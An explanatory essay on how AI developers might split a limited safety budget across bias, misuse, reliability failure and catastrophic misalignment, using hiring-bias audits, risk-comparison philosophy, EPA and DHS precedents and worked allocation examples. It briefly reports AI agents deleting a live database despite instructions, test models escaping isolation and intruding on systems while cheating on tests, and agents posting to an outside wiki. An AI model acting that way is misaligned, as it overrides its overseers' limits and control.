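# How AI developers divide a limited safety budget among different kinds of risk

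## The four kinds of risk and what a safety budget contains

Companies that build general-purpose AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, devote part of their resources to reducing the harm those systems do. This safety budget consists of staff, computing power, money, release time and management attention, and it has to cover harms that have little in common. Suppose a developer can add ten people to its safety work. They could look for unfairness in the advice its model gives employers choosing among job applicants. Or they could design tests for hidden misaligned aims, meaning goals a model pursues that its developers never intended and cannot detect by ordinary observation. The ten people cannot do both at once, and whoever assigns them must be able to explain the choice.

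### The four risks

Work on bias, misuse, reliability failure and catastrophic misalignment competes for such people. *AI Safety Part I* (Stamos, 2026), a set of lecture slides for a Stanford course, sorts safety problems differently, mainly by who or what causes the harm: the AI system itself, the AI system by accident, a human who uses it as a tool, or society's wide adoption of it. The slides mention discrimination elsewhere, as the concern of a separate community of fairness researchers.

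A model is biased when it systematically treats some groups of people worse or unfairly. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models pairs of fictitious applicants for real job postings. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The model decided whether to offer each applicant a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, offered an interview to only the White-named applicant in 953 of 24,024 pairs and to only the Black-named applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Of the thirteen newer models, nine favoured Black-named applicants, by 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points, and four showed no significant gap.

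The direction can also change with the task. Most of the newer models in that audit preferred women when choosing whom to interview. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with identical work records. By contrast, every model in this study estimated a higher salary for the male versions, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent on average. Some of that gap came from stereotyped adjectives, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, which the researchers had added along with the names and pronouns.

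A gap of one or two per cent is small in any single decision. It does harm only if it is repeated over many decisions and employers follow the advice. There is some evidence that they would. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with help from simulated models that had racial preferences. Participants followed the recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time, even when the bias was moderate.

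People who lose a job this way usually cannot tell. More than 15,000 people have joined an age-discrimination claim against Workday, which sells hiring software. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday replies that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored the overwhelming majority of them. It also says applicants describe the same rejection or silence from employers that had switched on the disputed features and from employers that had not. These are one side's arguments, and the hearing is in March 2027, but they point to a real difficulty. Researchers can measure bias in a test to a fraction of a percentage point and still be unable to show that it harmed a particular person.

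Misuse is harm that someone causes deliberately with a model, as in fraud, hacking or weapons work. Since April 2025 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation has recorded campaigns in which attackers imitate senior government officials with AI-generated voices, win the recipient's trust and then try to get access to accounts, sensitive information or money. In these scams the attacker chooses the victim, each loss is limited, and the harm tends to come to light fairly soon. Misuse of a model to build a biological weapon would be rare, but it could kill large numbers of people whom nobody had singled out. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. A developer that budgets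 for misuse as a single item is therefore combining two rather different problems.

Counts of misuse are poor. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers media reports of AI incidents and hazards of every kind. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) puts the monitor's totals at about 2,700 for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025 and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026, and warns that a rise in press reports doesn't necessarily mean a rise in harm. Computer Weekly, in its coverage of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, noted the lack of systematic data on how common and severe malicious use is.

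Reliability failure is harm from a model's honest mistakes, such as false statements or broken code, when nobody intends harm. In July 2025 a coding agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps and operates software on its own) deleted a company's live database although the user had asked it to pause changes to the code. The platform that supplied the agent quickly added safeguards, including separating live databases from those used for development. Mistakes are common, and most are probably trivial, but some are serious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 per cent of the medical questions put to them. Developers track error rates on standard test questions, but some failures appear only in real use. Some are also harder to notice and reverse than others. A deleted database is obvious and a backup may restore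 it, whereas a wrong diagnosis may go unnoticed for months and the harm to the patient may be irreversible.

Catastrophic misalignment means that a capable AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and causes very large or irreversible harm. It has not happened, so a real example can only show misalignment without the catastrophe. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and attributes it largely to attempts to cheat on the tests.

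Experts disagree about how likely the catastrophe is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes some who find even human extinction plausible, and others who think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report judged that current systems could not yet cause a lasting loss of control, but the evidence for this predates the OpenAI incident by more than half a year.

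People count warning signs in place of the catastrophe itself. METR, which evaluates AI models, keeps a list of *Documented AI Agent Incidents* and scores each one for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and for deception. The list has included 25 incidents with elements of both, and none in which an agent took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from its logs. Such a list can include only incidents that become known. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Independent researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

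The World Internet Conference compares risks by how often harm occurs, how fast it spreads and how much time remains to intervene, and also by its reach, duration and reversibility. Similar questions bring out the differences among the four risks:

| Risk | Who suffers | How often | How soon it shows | Reversible? | What people count today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Members of the disfavoured group | A small gap across very many decisions | Late, and only when someone compares many cases | In part: a developer can correct the model, but a lost job seldom comes back | Gaps between matched applicants in tests; lawsuits |
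| Misuse | Chosen victims; in the worst case the public | Often for fraud, rarely for weapons | Usually soon for fraud; possibly too late for weapons | Money sometimes, deaths never | Media and police reports; tests of dangerous abilities |
| Reliability failure | Users and those who depend on them | Very often, mostly with small effects | Often at once, sometimes after months | Often, where a backup or second check exists | Error rates on test questions; reported accidents |
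| Catastrophic misalignment | Potentially everyone | Never so far | Unknown; perhaps with little warning | Largely not | Incidents and tests that may be early signs |

These kinds of risk are harder to separate in practice than in a table. If the agent that deleted the database had lost track of the instruction to pause, the deletion was a reliability failure. The agent would be misaligned if it understood the instruction but went ahead in pursuit of some other goal, though the damage would look the same. Staff who investigate such cases may be working on both risks, and may not know which one they have reduced until they finish.

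### What the budget consists of

Staff are the most obvious part of a safety budget. Developers also use computing power for tests before release, safety training and supervision after release. According to Stamos, OpenAI devotes up to 16 per cent of the computing power that runs its models to a model that enforces its safety policies. After the July incident, the company also devoted more computing power to programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misaligned behaviour.

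Delay is also a cost, because the developer loses sales and falls behind competitors. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also slowed work on a model named Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as perhaps the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

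Access to models matters more for some risks than for others. Gao and colleagues, three researchers in a university finance department, audited fourteen models through commercial services that anyone can pay for. OpenAI's investigators needed the training records and written reasoning of a model that the company had never released. Ten people looking for hidden aims will make little progress without such access. Tighter access controls, which OpenAI adopted after July, guard against theft and escape but may also slow down the people who study the model.

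Management attention is the hardest part of a safety budget to quantify. An internal team at OpenAI had noticed some of the unauthorised behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled the first security response in early July did not recognise its significance. More staff might not have helped, because the team had already noticed the behaviour.

A developer cannot freely exchange one part of its safety budget for another. A company with ten million dollars to spend on ten experienced researchers still has to find them, persuade them to leave other jobs and give them months to learn its systems. Meanwhile, the senior people who train them have less time for their own work. Money buys computing power faster, but extra computing power is of little use to a team with nobody to design the experiments. Reassigning a statistician who specialises in employment discrimination does not make them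 an expert on hidden aims. Teams share the time gained from a delay, whereas an hour of a researcher's time usually goes to one project. If a release slips by four weeks for a weapons test, the people working on bias gain the same four weeks.

### Size, division and authority

The size of a safety budget is a separate question from how to divide it. A developer with 1,000 employees might assign 50 or 300 of them to safety, depending on how it weighs safety against new products, profit and speed. Dividing the budget means taking the total as given, say 100 safety staff, and deciding how many should work on bias, how many on misuse, and so on. A well-divided budget can still be too small, and a developer that triples its safety staff can still leave one risk with nobody working on it.

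A chief executive, a board committee, the heads of the safety teams or, through legal duties, a government could decide how to divide the budget. OpenAI put its review of the July incident under the oversight of its Safety and Security Committee, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Who holds the authority affects the outcome, but whoever holds it still needs a way to decide where to assign the next ten people.

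### Expected loss and marginal return

Two ideas from economics and risk management help to state that problem precisely. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) draws on an international safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Expected loss combines the two in one number by multiplying the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

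Take an invented case. A developer believes that in the coming year its coding agent has a 9 per cent chance of causing an accident that costs $10 million, a 1 per cent chance of causing one that costs $500 million, and otherwise will cause no loss. The expected loss is:

0.09 × $10 million + 0.01 × $500 million = $0.9 million + $5 million = $5.9 million

The $5.9 million loss is an average over a great many such years, not the amount lost in any one of them. About 85 per cent of it comes from an accident that will probably not happen.

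Marginal return is the reduction in expected loss from one more unit of effort. Suppose ten more engineers would lower the chance of the $500 million accident from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent. That would reduce the expected loss by 0.002 × $500 million, or $1 million, which is $100,000 per engineer. If another ten would lower the chance only to 0.7 per cent, they would reduce the expected loss by $500,000, or $50,000 each. The return depends on how much the work reduces the risk as well as on the size of the risk, so a risk with ten times the expected loss offers no return if nobody knows how to reduce it.

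To assign its ten people this way, the developer would need to estimate the marginal return on work against biased hiring advice and on work against hidden misaligned aims. Tests with matched résumés supply some of the numbers for hiring, but people disagree even about how likely hidden aims are. There is also no agreed unit for comparing a lost job with a lasting loss of control over AI.

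## Whether different harms can be compared in one unit

People who say that a lost job can't be compared with a lasting loss of control over AI may mean any of three things. First, the harms come in different units, such as interviews and deaths. Second, their sizes are often unknown. Third, the values at stake may have no common scale, even for someone who knows every relevant fact, and only this third problem is incommensurability.

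Different units are the least serious of these difficulties. A health service choosing between hip operations and vaccinations must also compare benefits measured in different units, and it still sets a budget, for example by estimating how many years of healthy life each would add. Unknown size is a harder problem, but it concerns facts. It is hard to estimate how likely a model is to help somebody build a weapon, but tests and experience may narrow the estimate. If unfairness and death have no common scale, however, no experiment can show how many unfair rejections are as bad as one death. A developer that confuses these last two difficulties may stop collecting data because the harms seem incomparable, or may pay for more data to settle a disagreement about values.

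According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some philosophers call two things incommensurable when one may rank above the other but nobody can say by how much. Others reserve the word for cases in which neither thing is better and the two are not equally good. Even the first, weaker meaning rules out a common unit, because a unit has to express how much better one thing is than another.

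### Common units

Willingness to pay is the amount of money people would give up to avoid a harm. Economists ask about it in surveys or infer it from behaviour, for instance from the extra wages employers must pay for dangerous work.

The value of a statistical life applies the same idea to small risks of death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million, which is roughly the figure US agencies use. It sums up many small trades between money and risk, and is not a price anyone has put on a particular person.

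Healthy life years measure harm without using money. If a person who would have lived in good health to 80 dies at 40, the loss is 40 healthy years. Each year of illness counts as the loss of a fraction of a healthy year, so two years with a condition that takes away a quarter of full health count as a loss of half a healthy year. Someone has to choose that fraction, usually by asking people how bad they think the condition is.

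### Converting a bias harm and a misuse harm

Suppose employers use an old model to screen 500,000 applications from Black applicants in a year and always follow its advice. The model costs these applicants an interview in 2 per cent of cases, close to the gap that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo, though not in newer models. The other figures are invented. One interview in ten leads to a job, and an applicant who misses a job loses $10,000 in earnings before finding another:

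500,000 × 0.02 = 10,000 lost interviews

10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000 lost jobs

1,000 × $10,000 = $10 million

For the misuse harm, suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model will this year give someone the help they need to carry out a biological attack, and that the attack would kill 10,000 people:

10,000 deaths × 1/10,000 = 1 expected death

1 × $10 million = $10 million

With these figures the two harms are equal. The comparison depends most on the assumed chance of an attack. At 1 in 1,000, the misuse harm rises to $100 million, and at 1 in 100,000 it falls to $1 million. Doubling the value of a statistical life would only double the misuse harm. Experts could easily disagree a hundredfold about the chance of such an attack, so most of the dispute would be about the size of the risk rather than the value of a life.

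The bias figure also depends on whether the developer subtracts the gains of the people hired in place of the rejected applicants. Employers still fill the 1,000 jobs, so if the people hired gain as much as the rejected applicants lose, the net loss is close to zero, apart from whatever the employers lose by passing over better candidates. The developer may therefore record $10 million or almost nothing. Choosing between these figures requires a moral judgment about whether one person's gain can cancel another's unfair loss, which can't be resolved by collecting more data.

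A different unit can also change the ranking. Healthy life years, for example, count the stress of a lost job but not the lost wages. Suppose the stress of each lost job takes away a twentieth of the applicant's full health for three months. The 1,000 lost jobs then add up to 12.5 lost healthy years. One expected death, counted as 40 lost healthy years, is more than three times as bad, although the two harms were equal in dollars.

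Measuring harm in money or health misses some of it. If a model rejects an applicant because of her name and she finds an equally good job the next day, she has lost no money or health, but the model has still treated her unfairly. Neither unit reflects whether 1,000 rejections fall on 1,000 people or on 50 people who face the same model at every employer.

A developer could try to price the unfairness itself by asking people what they would pay to avoid it. If the answer were $1,000 for each lost interview, the bias harm would double to $20 million. However, people with little money can offer less, so the same unfair treatment would count for less when the applicant was poor. People also cannot offer money to prevent something they have never heard of. *Reducing Risk* (1990), a report by outside experts on the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board, objects to willingness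 to pay on similar grounds. It points out that few people would pay to protect plankton and fungi, yet valuable ecosystems depend on them. It also says that the public's view of risk includes values such as justice and equity, which are hard to quantify but which government has a duty to protect.

Ziosi and colleagues describe cost-benefit analysis and methods that weigh several criteria as largely untested on advanced AI, and note that cost-benefit analysis works poorly for harms that nobody can quantify. Some of the researchers they cite propose numerical thresholds for discrimination, while others doubt that harms to people's rights can be expressed numerically without serious conceptual problems.

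### The small-improvement argument

Joseph Raz illustrates the best-known argument that some values have no common scale with a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other, even if the legal career is slightly improved.

The same argument works for a safety budget. To set aside the problem of unknown size, suppose the developer knows exactly what two projects would achieve. Project A would save 1,000 people from losing a job through biased screening. Project B would prevent three deaths. Project A+ is the same as A but would save 1,001 people. The argument has three premises about the overall good that the projects do:

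1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ is better than A but not better than B, so A and B cannot be equally good. The first premise already rules out either one being better than the other. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so if the premises are true, no single number can express how good each project is.

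The second premise is hard to deny. The first and third rest on judgement, and somebody who is sure that three deaths are worse than 1,000 lost jobs will reject the first. But that person can raise the number of lost jobs to 10,000 or 100,000 until they are no longer sure, and then ask whether one more lost job would make them sure which is worse. Most people would probably say it would not.

People who cannot choose between preventing unemployment and preventing bereavement may simply not know enough about what each does to a life. Perhaps one choice is better, and people who knew more would see it. This objection to calling the harms incomparable is strong for a real safety budget, where many of the facts are missing. If a developer cannot decide between work on bias and work on hidden aims, that is very little evidence that the harms can't be compared, because the developer doesn't know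 what either kind of work would achieve.

Other critics, including the philosopher John Broome, attribute the difficulty to vague language. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs does not help. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that A is better than B. Broome also argues that vagueness and incommensurability cannot exist together, but his argument relies on a principle about comparisons to which other philosophers have found many counterexamples. Under either explanation, a more exact count of jobs and deaths would not settle a developer's choice.

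Ruth Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, accepts the small-improvement argument but argues that the options can still be compared. Philosophers had usually assumed that if two things are comparable, one must be better than, worse than or equal to the other. Chang adds a fourth relation, being "on a par". Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither was more creative than the other, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal, but their creativity can still be compared.

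Chang defends this by describing an imaginary series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before. The series starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart, so Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. Chang argues that a small difference in one respect cannot make two comparable things incomparable, so Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. The weak point is that many small differences may add up to a large one. Similar reasoning would show that a man with no hair is not bald, from the premise that removing one hair never makes a man bald.

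Chang holds that if two projects are on a par, a developer may reasonably choose either and then commit itself to that choice. Without that commitment, a developer might move ten people from a bias project to a misuse project that is on a par with it, then to a slightly worse bias project that is still on a par with the misuse project, and then to a slightly worse misuse project. It could defend every move, yet its safety work would get steadily worse. Broome answers that a developer that picks the misuse project over the first bias project has also rejected every worse bias project. It may change its mind later, but then it has to disown the earlier decision.

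### Whether a forced choice reveals an exchange rate

An economist might reply that the developer has to compare these harms anyway, because it must assign its people somewhere. If it chooses to save the 1,000 jobs rather than prevent the three deaths, it acts as though one death were no worse than about 333 lost jobs. If it later chooses to prevent five deaths rather than save 1,000 jobs, it acts as though one death were at least as bad as 200 lost jobs. After enough decisions, an outsider could work out the developer's exchange rate to within a fairly narrow range. On this view, the developer has an exchange rate even if it never states one, and would do better to choose one openly.

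There is a good practical argument for comparing harms in one unit. Suppose one team turns down a project that would prevent a death for $1 million while another team spends $20 million to prevent one. The developer could save more lives with the same budget by moving money from the second team to the first, and setting an explicit limit on spending per death prevented would reveal this.

However, that example has deaths on both sides, and deaths can clearly be compared with deaths. When the harms differ, a developer's choice of one project does not show that it thought the other worse. On a theory of choice associated with the economist Amartya Sen, a chooser need only pick an option that is not worse than any other. Nor does a developer's willingness to choose either project show that the two are equally valuable. If they were, any small improvement to one would make it the better choice,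 and according to the small-improvement argument, it need not. A company's choice may also reflect a lawsuit or which team had a vacancy.

Some people refuse to make such trades at all. Raz gives the example of someone who is indignant at being offered money to leave their spouse for a month. He thinks that being capable of companionship partly requires believing that it cannot be traded for money. A fairness researcher might similarly say that anyone willing to trade away equal treatment for enough of something else does not really value it. Chang objects that this view makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person has joined. The view also gives little help to a manager with ten people to assign, who must leave some harm unaddressed whatever anyone believes about such trades.

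The economist's reply is still partly persuasive when a developer makes such decisions repeatedly. A range of 200 to 333 lost jobs per death is useful to know, even if nothing determines an exact figure within it. If another choice implied that a death counted for at least 500 lost jobs, the developer would have contradicted itself and could look for the reason.

### Weighted scoring, strict priority and minimum standards

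A developer that distrusts a single unit can instead give each project marks on several criteria, multiply each mark by a weight and add up the results. Here are two invented projects with marks out of ten. The weights are for people affected, severity and irreversibility, in that order:

| Project | People affected | Severity | Irreversibility | Total with weights of 60, 20 and 20 per cent | Total with weights of 40, 30 and 30 per cent |
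|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of hiring advice | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Test for weapons knowledge | 2 | 9 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

The audit scores highest under only one of the two sets of weights. The weights act as exchange rates between harms. With 60 per cent on people affected and 20 per cent on severity, one mark for people affected counts as much as three for severity. Weighted scoring therefore still relies on a common scale, but it lets colleagues see the marks and weights and argue about them.

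Extinction is hard to score with this method. If an attack that kills 10,000 people scores nine out of ten for severity, the death of all eight billion people can score only one point more, although it involves 800,000 times as many deaths. Stretching the scale to fit extinction would leave every other harm with a score close to zero.

The totals can also look far more exact than they are. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), written by a committee of experts at the request of Congress, describes an index of protection for a group of sites. The index was a weighted average of specialists' scores for fences, gates, guards and other protections. In a demonstration with made-up data for downtown Chicago, it rose from 52.48 to 68.78 after improvements, which the presenters called a 31.06 per cent decrease in vulnerability.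 The committee could not tell whether this meant 31 per cent less money lost, 31 per cent fewer casualties or something else. If the scores were accurate only to within 20 per cent, the true index could have fallen from 63 to 55. The committee advised the department to keep and report the separate estimates whenever it combined them in a weighted sum.

Strict priority needs no weights, because one harm comes first and the others matter only when two options reduce it equally well. The philosopher James Griffin calls this "trumping," meaning that any amount of one value, however small, is worth more than any amount of another. Trumping does not require the values to be incommensurable, since both could still be measurable.

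Suppose a developer gives strict priority to preventing human extinction. It must then assign each additional researcher to that risk as long as they can reduce it at all. Nobody would work on bias unless that work also reduced the risk of extinction. The first few researchers might reduce the risk substantially, but the rule would still apply to the thousandth, who might reduce it by only one in a trillion.

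In a common unit, eight billion deaths at $10 million each come to $80,000 trillion, so reducing the chance of extinction by one in a trillion is worth $80,000. Ending the hiring bias in the earlier example was worth $10 million on the less forgiving way of counting, so a common unit favors that project. Under strict priority, the developer would choose the $80,000 project instead. Anyone who rejects this result must also reject strict priority, but may still think that extinction deserves most of the budget. Extinction is also hard to value in a common unit, because the calculation counts only people now alive, and moral views differ greatly on how much the loss of later generations would add.

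Griffin also describes a weaker relation, in which once there is enough of one value, a second value outranks any further amount of the first. This is close to a minimum standard, which requires a certain level of protection against each risk and leaves the developer free to divide the rest of the budget. Other industries have numerical standards. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that a failure which would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For a British nuclear plant, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those figures, the usual principle is to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which makes cost a consideration again.

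If a developer sets a minimum standard for each kind of harm, work on bias keeps some staff even if preventing extinction matters far more. For example, the developer might require that no model show a gap of more than half a percentage point between matched applicants, and assign enough people to meet that standard. But the standards developers have adopted mostly concern severe risks.

A developer may not have enough staff to meet all its standards. Suppose it has 100 safety staff, but needs 30 to meet its standard for bias, 20 for reliability, 40 for misuse and 40 for catastrophic misalignment. It is 30 people short. Unless it increases the budget, it must relax at least one standard, and choosing which one requires comparing the harms. The developer may also be unable to prove that it has met a standard. An aircraft maker can draw on long records of how parts fail, but nobody has such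 records for hidden aims in a model, so a limit of one in a million would be impossible to check.

### The EPA's ranking of environmental risks

The EPA faced a similar problem in the 1980s. Its staff and money had to cover cancer, other illness, and damage to nature and property, and separate laws governed its programmes. About 75 of its managers and experts spent nine months comparing 31 environmental problems. Morgenstern (1987), who directed the office responsible for the study, explained how they did it in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*.

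Four groups of experts ranked the problems separately for cancer, other health risks, ecological damage and "welfare", which included poor visibility and damage to materials. Nobody combined the rankings or decided that one type of harm was more important than another. No problem ranked high on all four lists or low on all four. Workers' exposure to chemicals, for example, ranked high for both kinds of health risk and low for ecology and welfare, while physical damage to aquatic habitats showed the opposite pattern. Any overall ranking would have depended on how much weight the experts gave to people's health relative to nature.

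Harms can differ widely even within one category of risk. In an appendix to EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987), the group that assessed health risks other than cancer wrote that there was no accepted common denominator for the effects it had to compare, which ranged from mottled teeth to death by pesticide poisoning. Other groups could count cancer cases or add up welfare losses in dollars. This group scored a few chemicals for each problem on severity, potency and exposure, then sorted 25 of the problems into high, medium and low risk and left six unranked. Its members thought that total risk differed by a factor of about 100 or more from one class to the next. If so, even large errors in the scores would seldom have moved a problem from low to high. But they also admitted that their method was rough and that others could probably not replicate it.

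The rankings did not match EPA's priorities, which were closer to public opinion. The agency put a great deal of effort into hazardous waste sites, which posed medium or low risks, and little into indoor air pollution, which posed high risks. Congress's auditors at the GAO attributed part of the mismatch to the dozen or so environmental laws, which left EPA little freedom to move resources towards the largest risks.

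Morgenstern warned against simply shifting money to the top-ranked problems. Some risks were low because the agency was already spending heavily on them, and they could rise if it stopped. The study also left out the cost of reducing each risk, so it could not show where the next dollar would do the most good. According to LSU Law, the study later became a "cudgel" for people who wanted cost-benefit tests for all environmental protections, even though it had deliberately not added up different harms.

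In 1989 the head of the EPA asked its Science Advisory Board to review the work. The board's committee of 39 experts was to merge the two health rankings into one, and the ecological and welfare rankings into another, as far as possible. The ecology and welfare experts managed a partial merger, sorting problems into high, medium and low risk. They put habitat destruction, loss of species, ozone depletion and climate change at the top because these affected very large areas and would take a long time to reverse. The health experts did not rank the problems, but they named four, including outdoor air pollution and workers' exposure to chemicals, for which the data most firmly supported a high rating.

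Missing data were only part of the difficulty in comparing harms. The EPA Science Advisory Board's committee asked whether a health risk to old people is more or less serious than one to infants, and whether cancer is worse than harm to reproduction. The board concluded that subjective values would always influence such rankings, and should. It still wanted the agency to direct its efforts where they could reduce risk most, so it evidently thought comparison was useful even without a unit that everyone accepted.

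### Terrorism and natural disasters

By 2010, the US Department of Homeland Security was working towards a common scale for terrorism, natural disasters and other dangers. One of its working papers concluded, after an informal poll of risk analysts who volunteered, that terrorism and natural hazards could be compared, but that using the same scale for both might be a problem.

The National Research Council committee advised the department to stop trying for the time being. It concluded that a single measure for such different risks was "not a practical goal" and would probably mislead. Long records of floods help analysts estimate the chance of the next one, but a terrorist attack may have no precedent. Terrorists can also change their plans when they see new defences, so their chance of success depends partly on what the department does. The social effects of an attack are also hard to predict,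 because they depend on how the public and the government react.

These objections are mainly that the size of the risk is unknown and the methods are immature. The committee left open the possibility that better methods would one day make the comparison feasible, and it did not claim that deaths from terrorism and deaths from floods have no common scale. In AI, reliability failures are more like floods, because developers can collect error rates for them, while misuse and catastrophic misalignment are more like terrorism, because a person or a model may adapt to the safeguards.

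The committee recommended "comparative risk analysis" instead of a single measure. Analysts study each risk in the measures that suit it and present the results side by side. Leaders then look for options that the various people affected would find adequate, and use their own judgement to choose among them. This avoids false precision but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the leaders judged well.

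The committee was more hopeful about comparing ways of reducing risk than about comparing the risks themselves. Doctors who can recognise an unfamiliar disease and laboratories that can identify it are useful in both a biological attack and a natural epidemic, so funders don't have to decide which is worse before paying for them. Similarly, some AI safety work reduces more than one risk. Better isolation of a model under test can make it harder for a thief to steal the model and for the model to escape. An audit for bias in hiring advice does neither, so a developer choosing between the audit and the isolation work still has to weigh bias against theft and escape.

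## Giving the next unit of effort to the risk where it reduces most harm

If a developer settles on a common unit of harm despite its doubts, it can divide its staff using a standard method from economics. Each additional person goes to the risk where they will reduce expected loss the most, and the manager keeps moving people between teams until no move would reduce it further.

### Equal returns from the last person

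If the last person to join the misuse team reduces expected loss by three points a year and the last person to join the bias team reduces it by one, moving someone from bias to misuse lowers the total loss by about two points a year. As long as each team does its most useful work first, the next move gains less, because the misuse team adds work that is less useful than before and the bias team gives up work that is more useful. Moving people stops helping once marginal returns are equal, meaning that the last person on each team reduces expected loss by the same amount. Some risks may have no staff, because even the first person working on them would reduce expected loss by less than the last person on any staffed team.

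Giving the next unit of effort to the risk where it reduces the most harm is different from putting everyone on the largest risk or assigning staff in proportion to the size of each risk. Hammitt's *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis* illustrates the difference with three hypothetical risks, A, B and C, listed from largest to smallest. The next dollar would reduce C the most and B the least, so a funder with a little new money should consider them in the order C, A, B.

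Ranking by size also depends on how people group the risks. Hammitt notes that air pollution may rank high as a whole, but if analysts list each pollutant separately, some will rank high and others low. Misuse might likewise top a developer's list as a single item but rank lower once split into fraud, hacking and weapons work. Hammitt concedes that ranking ways of reducing risk takes much more information, including what each costs, how well it works and which other risks it makes worse. Ranking by size is a reasonable substitute when the largest risks are also the cheapest to reduce.

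### An example with 100 staff

Suppose a developer has 100 safety staff. Each year, bias would cause 100 points of harm if nobody worked on it, misuse 200, reliability failure 150 and catastrophic misalignment 50. Suppose also that assigning x people to a risk multiplies its harm by exp(−x/20), so about 14 people halve the harm and another 14 halve what remains. The numbers and the formula are invented.

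One more person always removes about a twentieth of the remaining loss. If the last person on every team is to remove the same amount, all four risks must therefore end up with the same remaining loss, R. A risk with an untreated loss of L reaches R when

L × exp(−x/20) = R, or x = 20 × ln(L/R)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The four values of x must add up to 100, and solving for R gives

R = (100 × 200 × 150 × 50)^(1/4) × exp(−100/80) = 110.7 × 0.2865 = 31.7

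The best division puts about 23 people on bias, 37 on misuse, 31 on reliability and 9 on misalignment. Total loss falls from 500 points to about 127, and the last person on each team removes about 1.6 points. Other divisions do worse, though not always by much:

| Division | Bias | Misuse | Reliability | Misalignment | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal marginal returns | 23 | 37 | 31 | 9 | 127 |
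| In proportion to size | 20 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 128 |
| Equal teams | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 143 |
| Everyone on the largest risk | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 301 |

Dividing staff in proportion to the size of each risk does almost as well as the best division because the example assumes that people are equally good at reducing every risk. Suppose misuse were twenty times harder to reduce, so that it took 400 people to do what 20 do now. The first person on misuse would then remove only half a point. The developer would do best to put nobody on misuse, its largest risk, and divide everyone among the other three, for a total loss of 252. Dividing staff by size would still put 40 people on misuse, for a total loss of 282.

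The guess about misalignment matters far more. Here is the best division if the untreated loss from misalignment is 50, 500 or 5,000 points and everything else stays the same:

| Misalignment loss | Bias | Misuse | Reliability | Misalignment | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23 | 37 | 31 | 9 | 127 |
| 500 | 11 | 25 | 20 | 44 | 226 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 14 | 8 | 78 | 401 |

The allocation depends almost entirely on one uncertain number, and each tenfold increase in it moves about 35 of the 100 staff to misalignment. In the last row, the bias team gets no staff, but only by a narrow margin. Its first member would remove 5.00 points, while the last person on each of the other teams removes 5.02. A developer that cares about equal treatment for its own sake could set a minimum of ten people on bias with a fairly small increase in total loss, from 401 to 416.

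Whichever risk ranks highest may also be overestimated because of the "optimizer's curse", which the blogger titotal (2026) discusses in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*. When people rank causes by estimates that contain random errors, the top causes tend to be there partly because the errors raised their estimates, and the least certain estimates have the largest errors. If the figure of 5,000 points came from the most speculative of many guesses, it is probably too high. That doesn't mean the true figure is small, and a developer that left misalignment out because the number was unreliable would in effect be guessing zero. The developer has to make some guess, but it can hedge against being wrong or pay for a better estimate.

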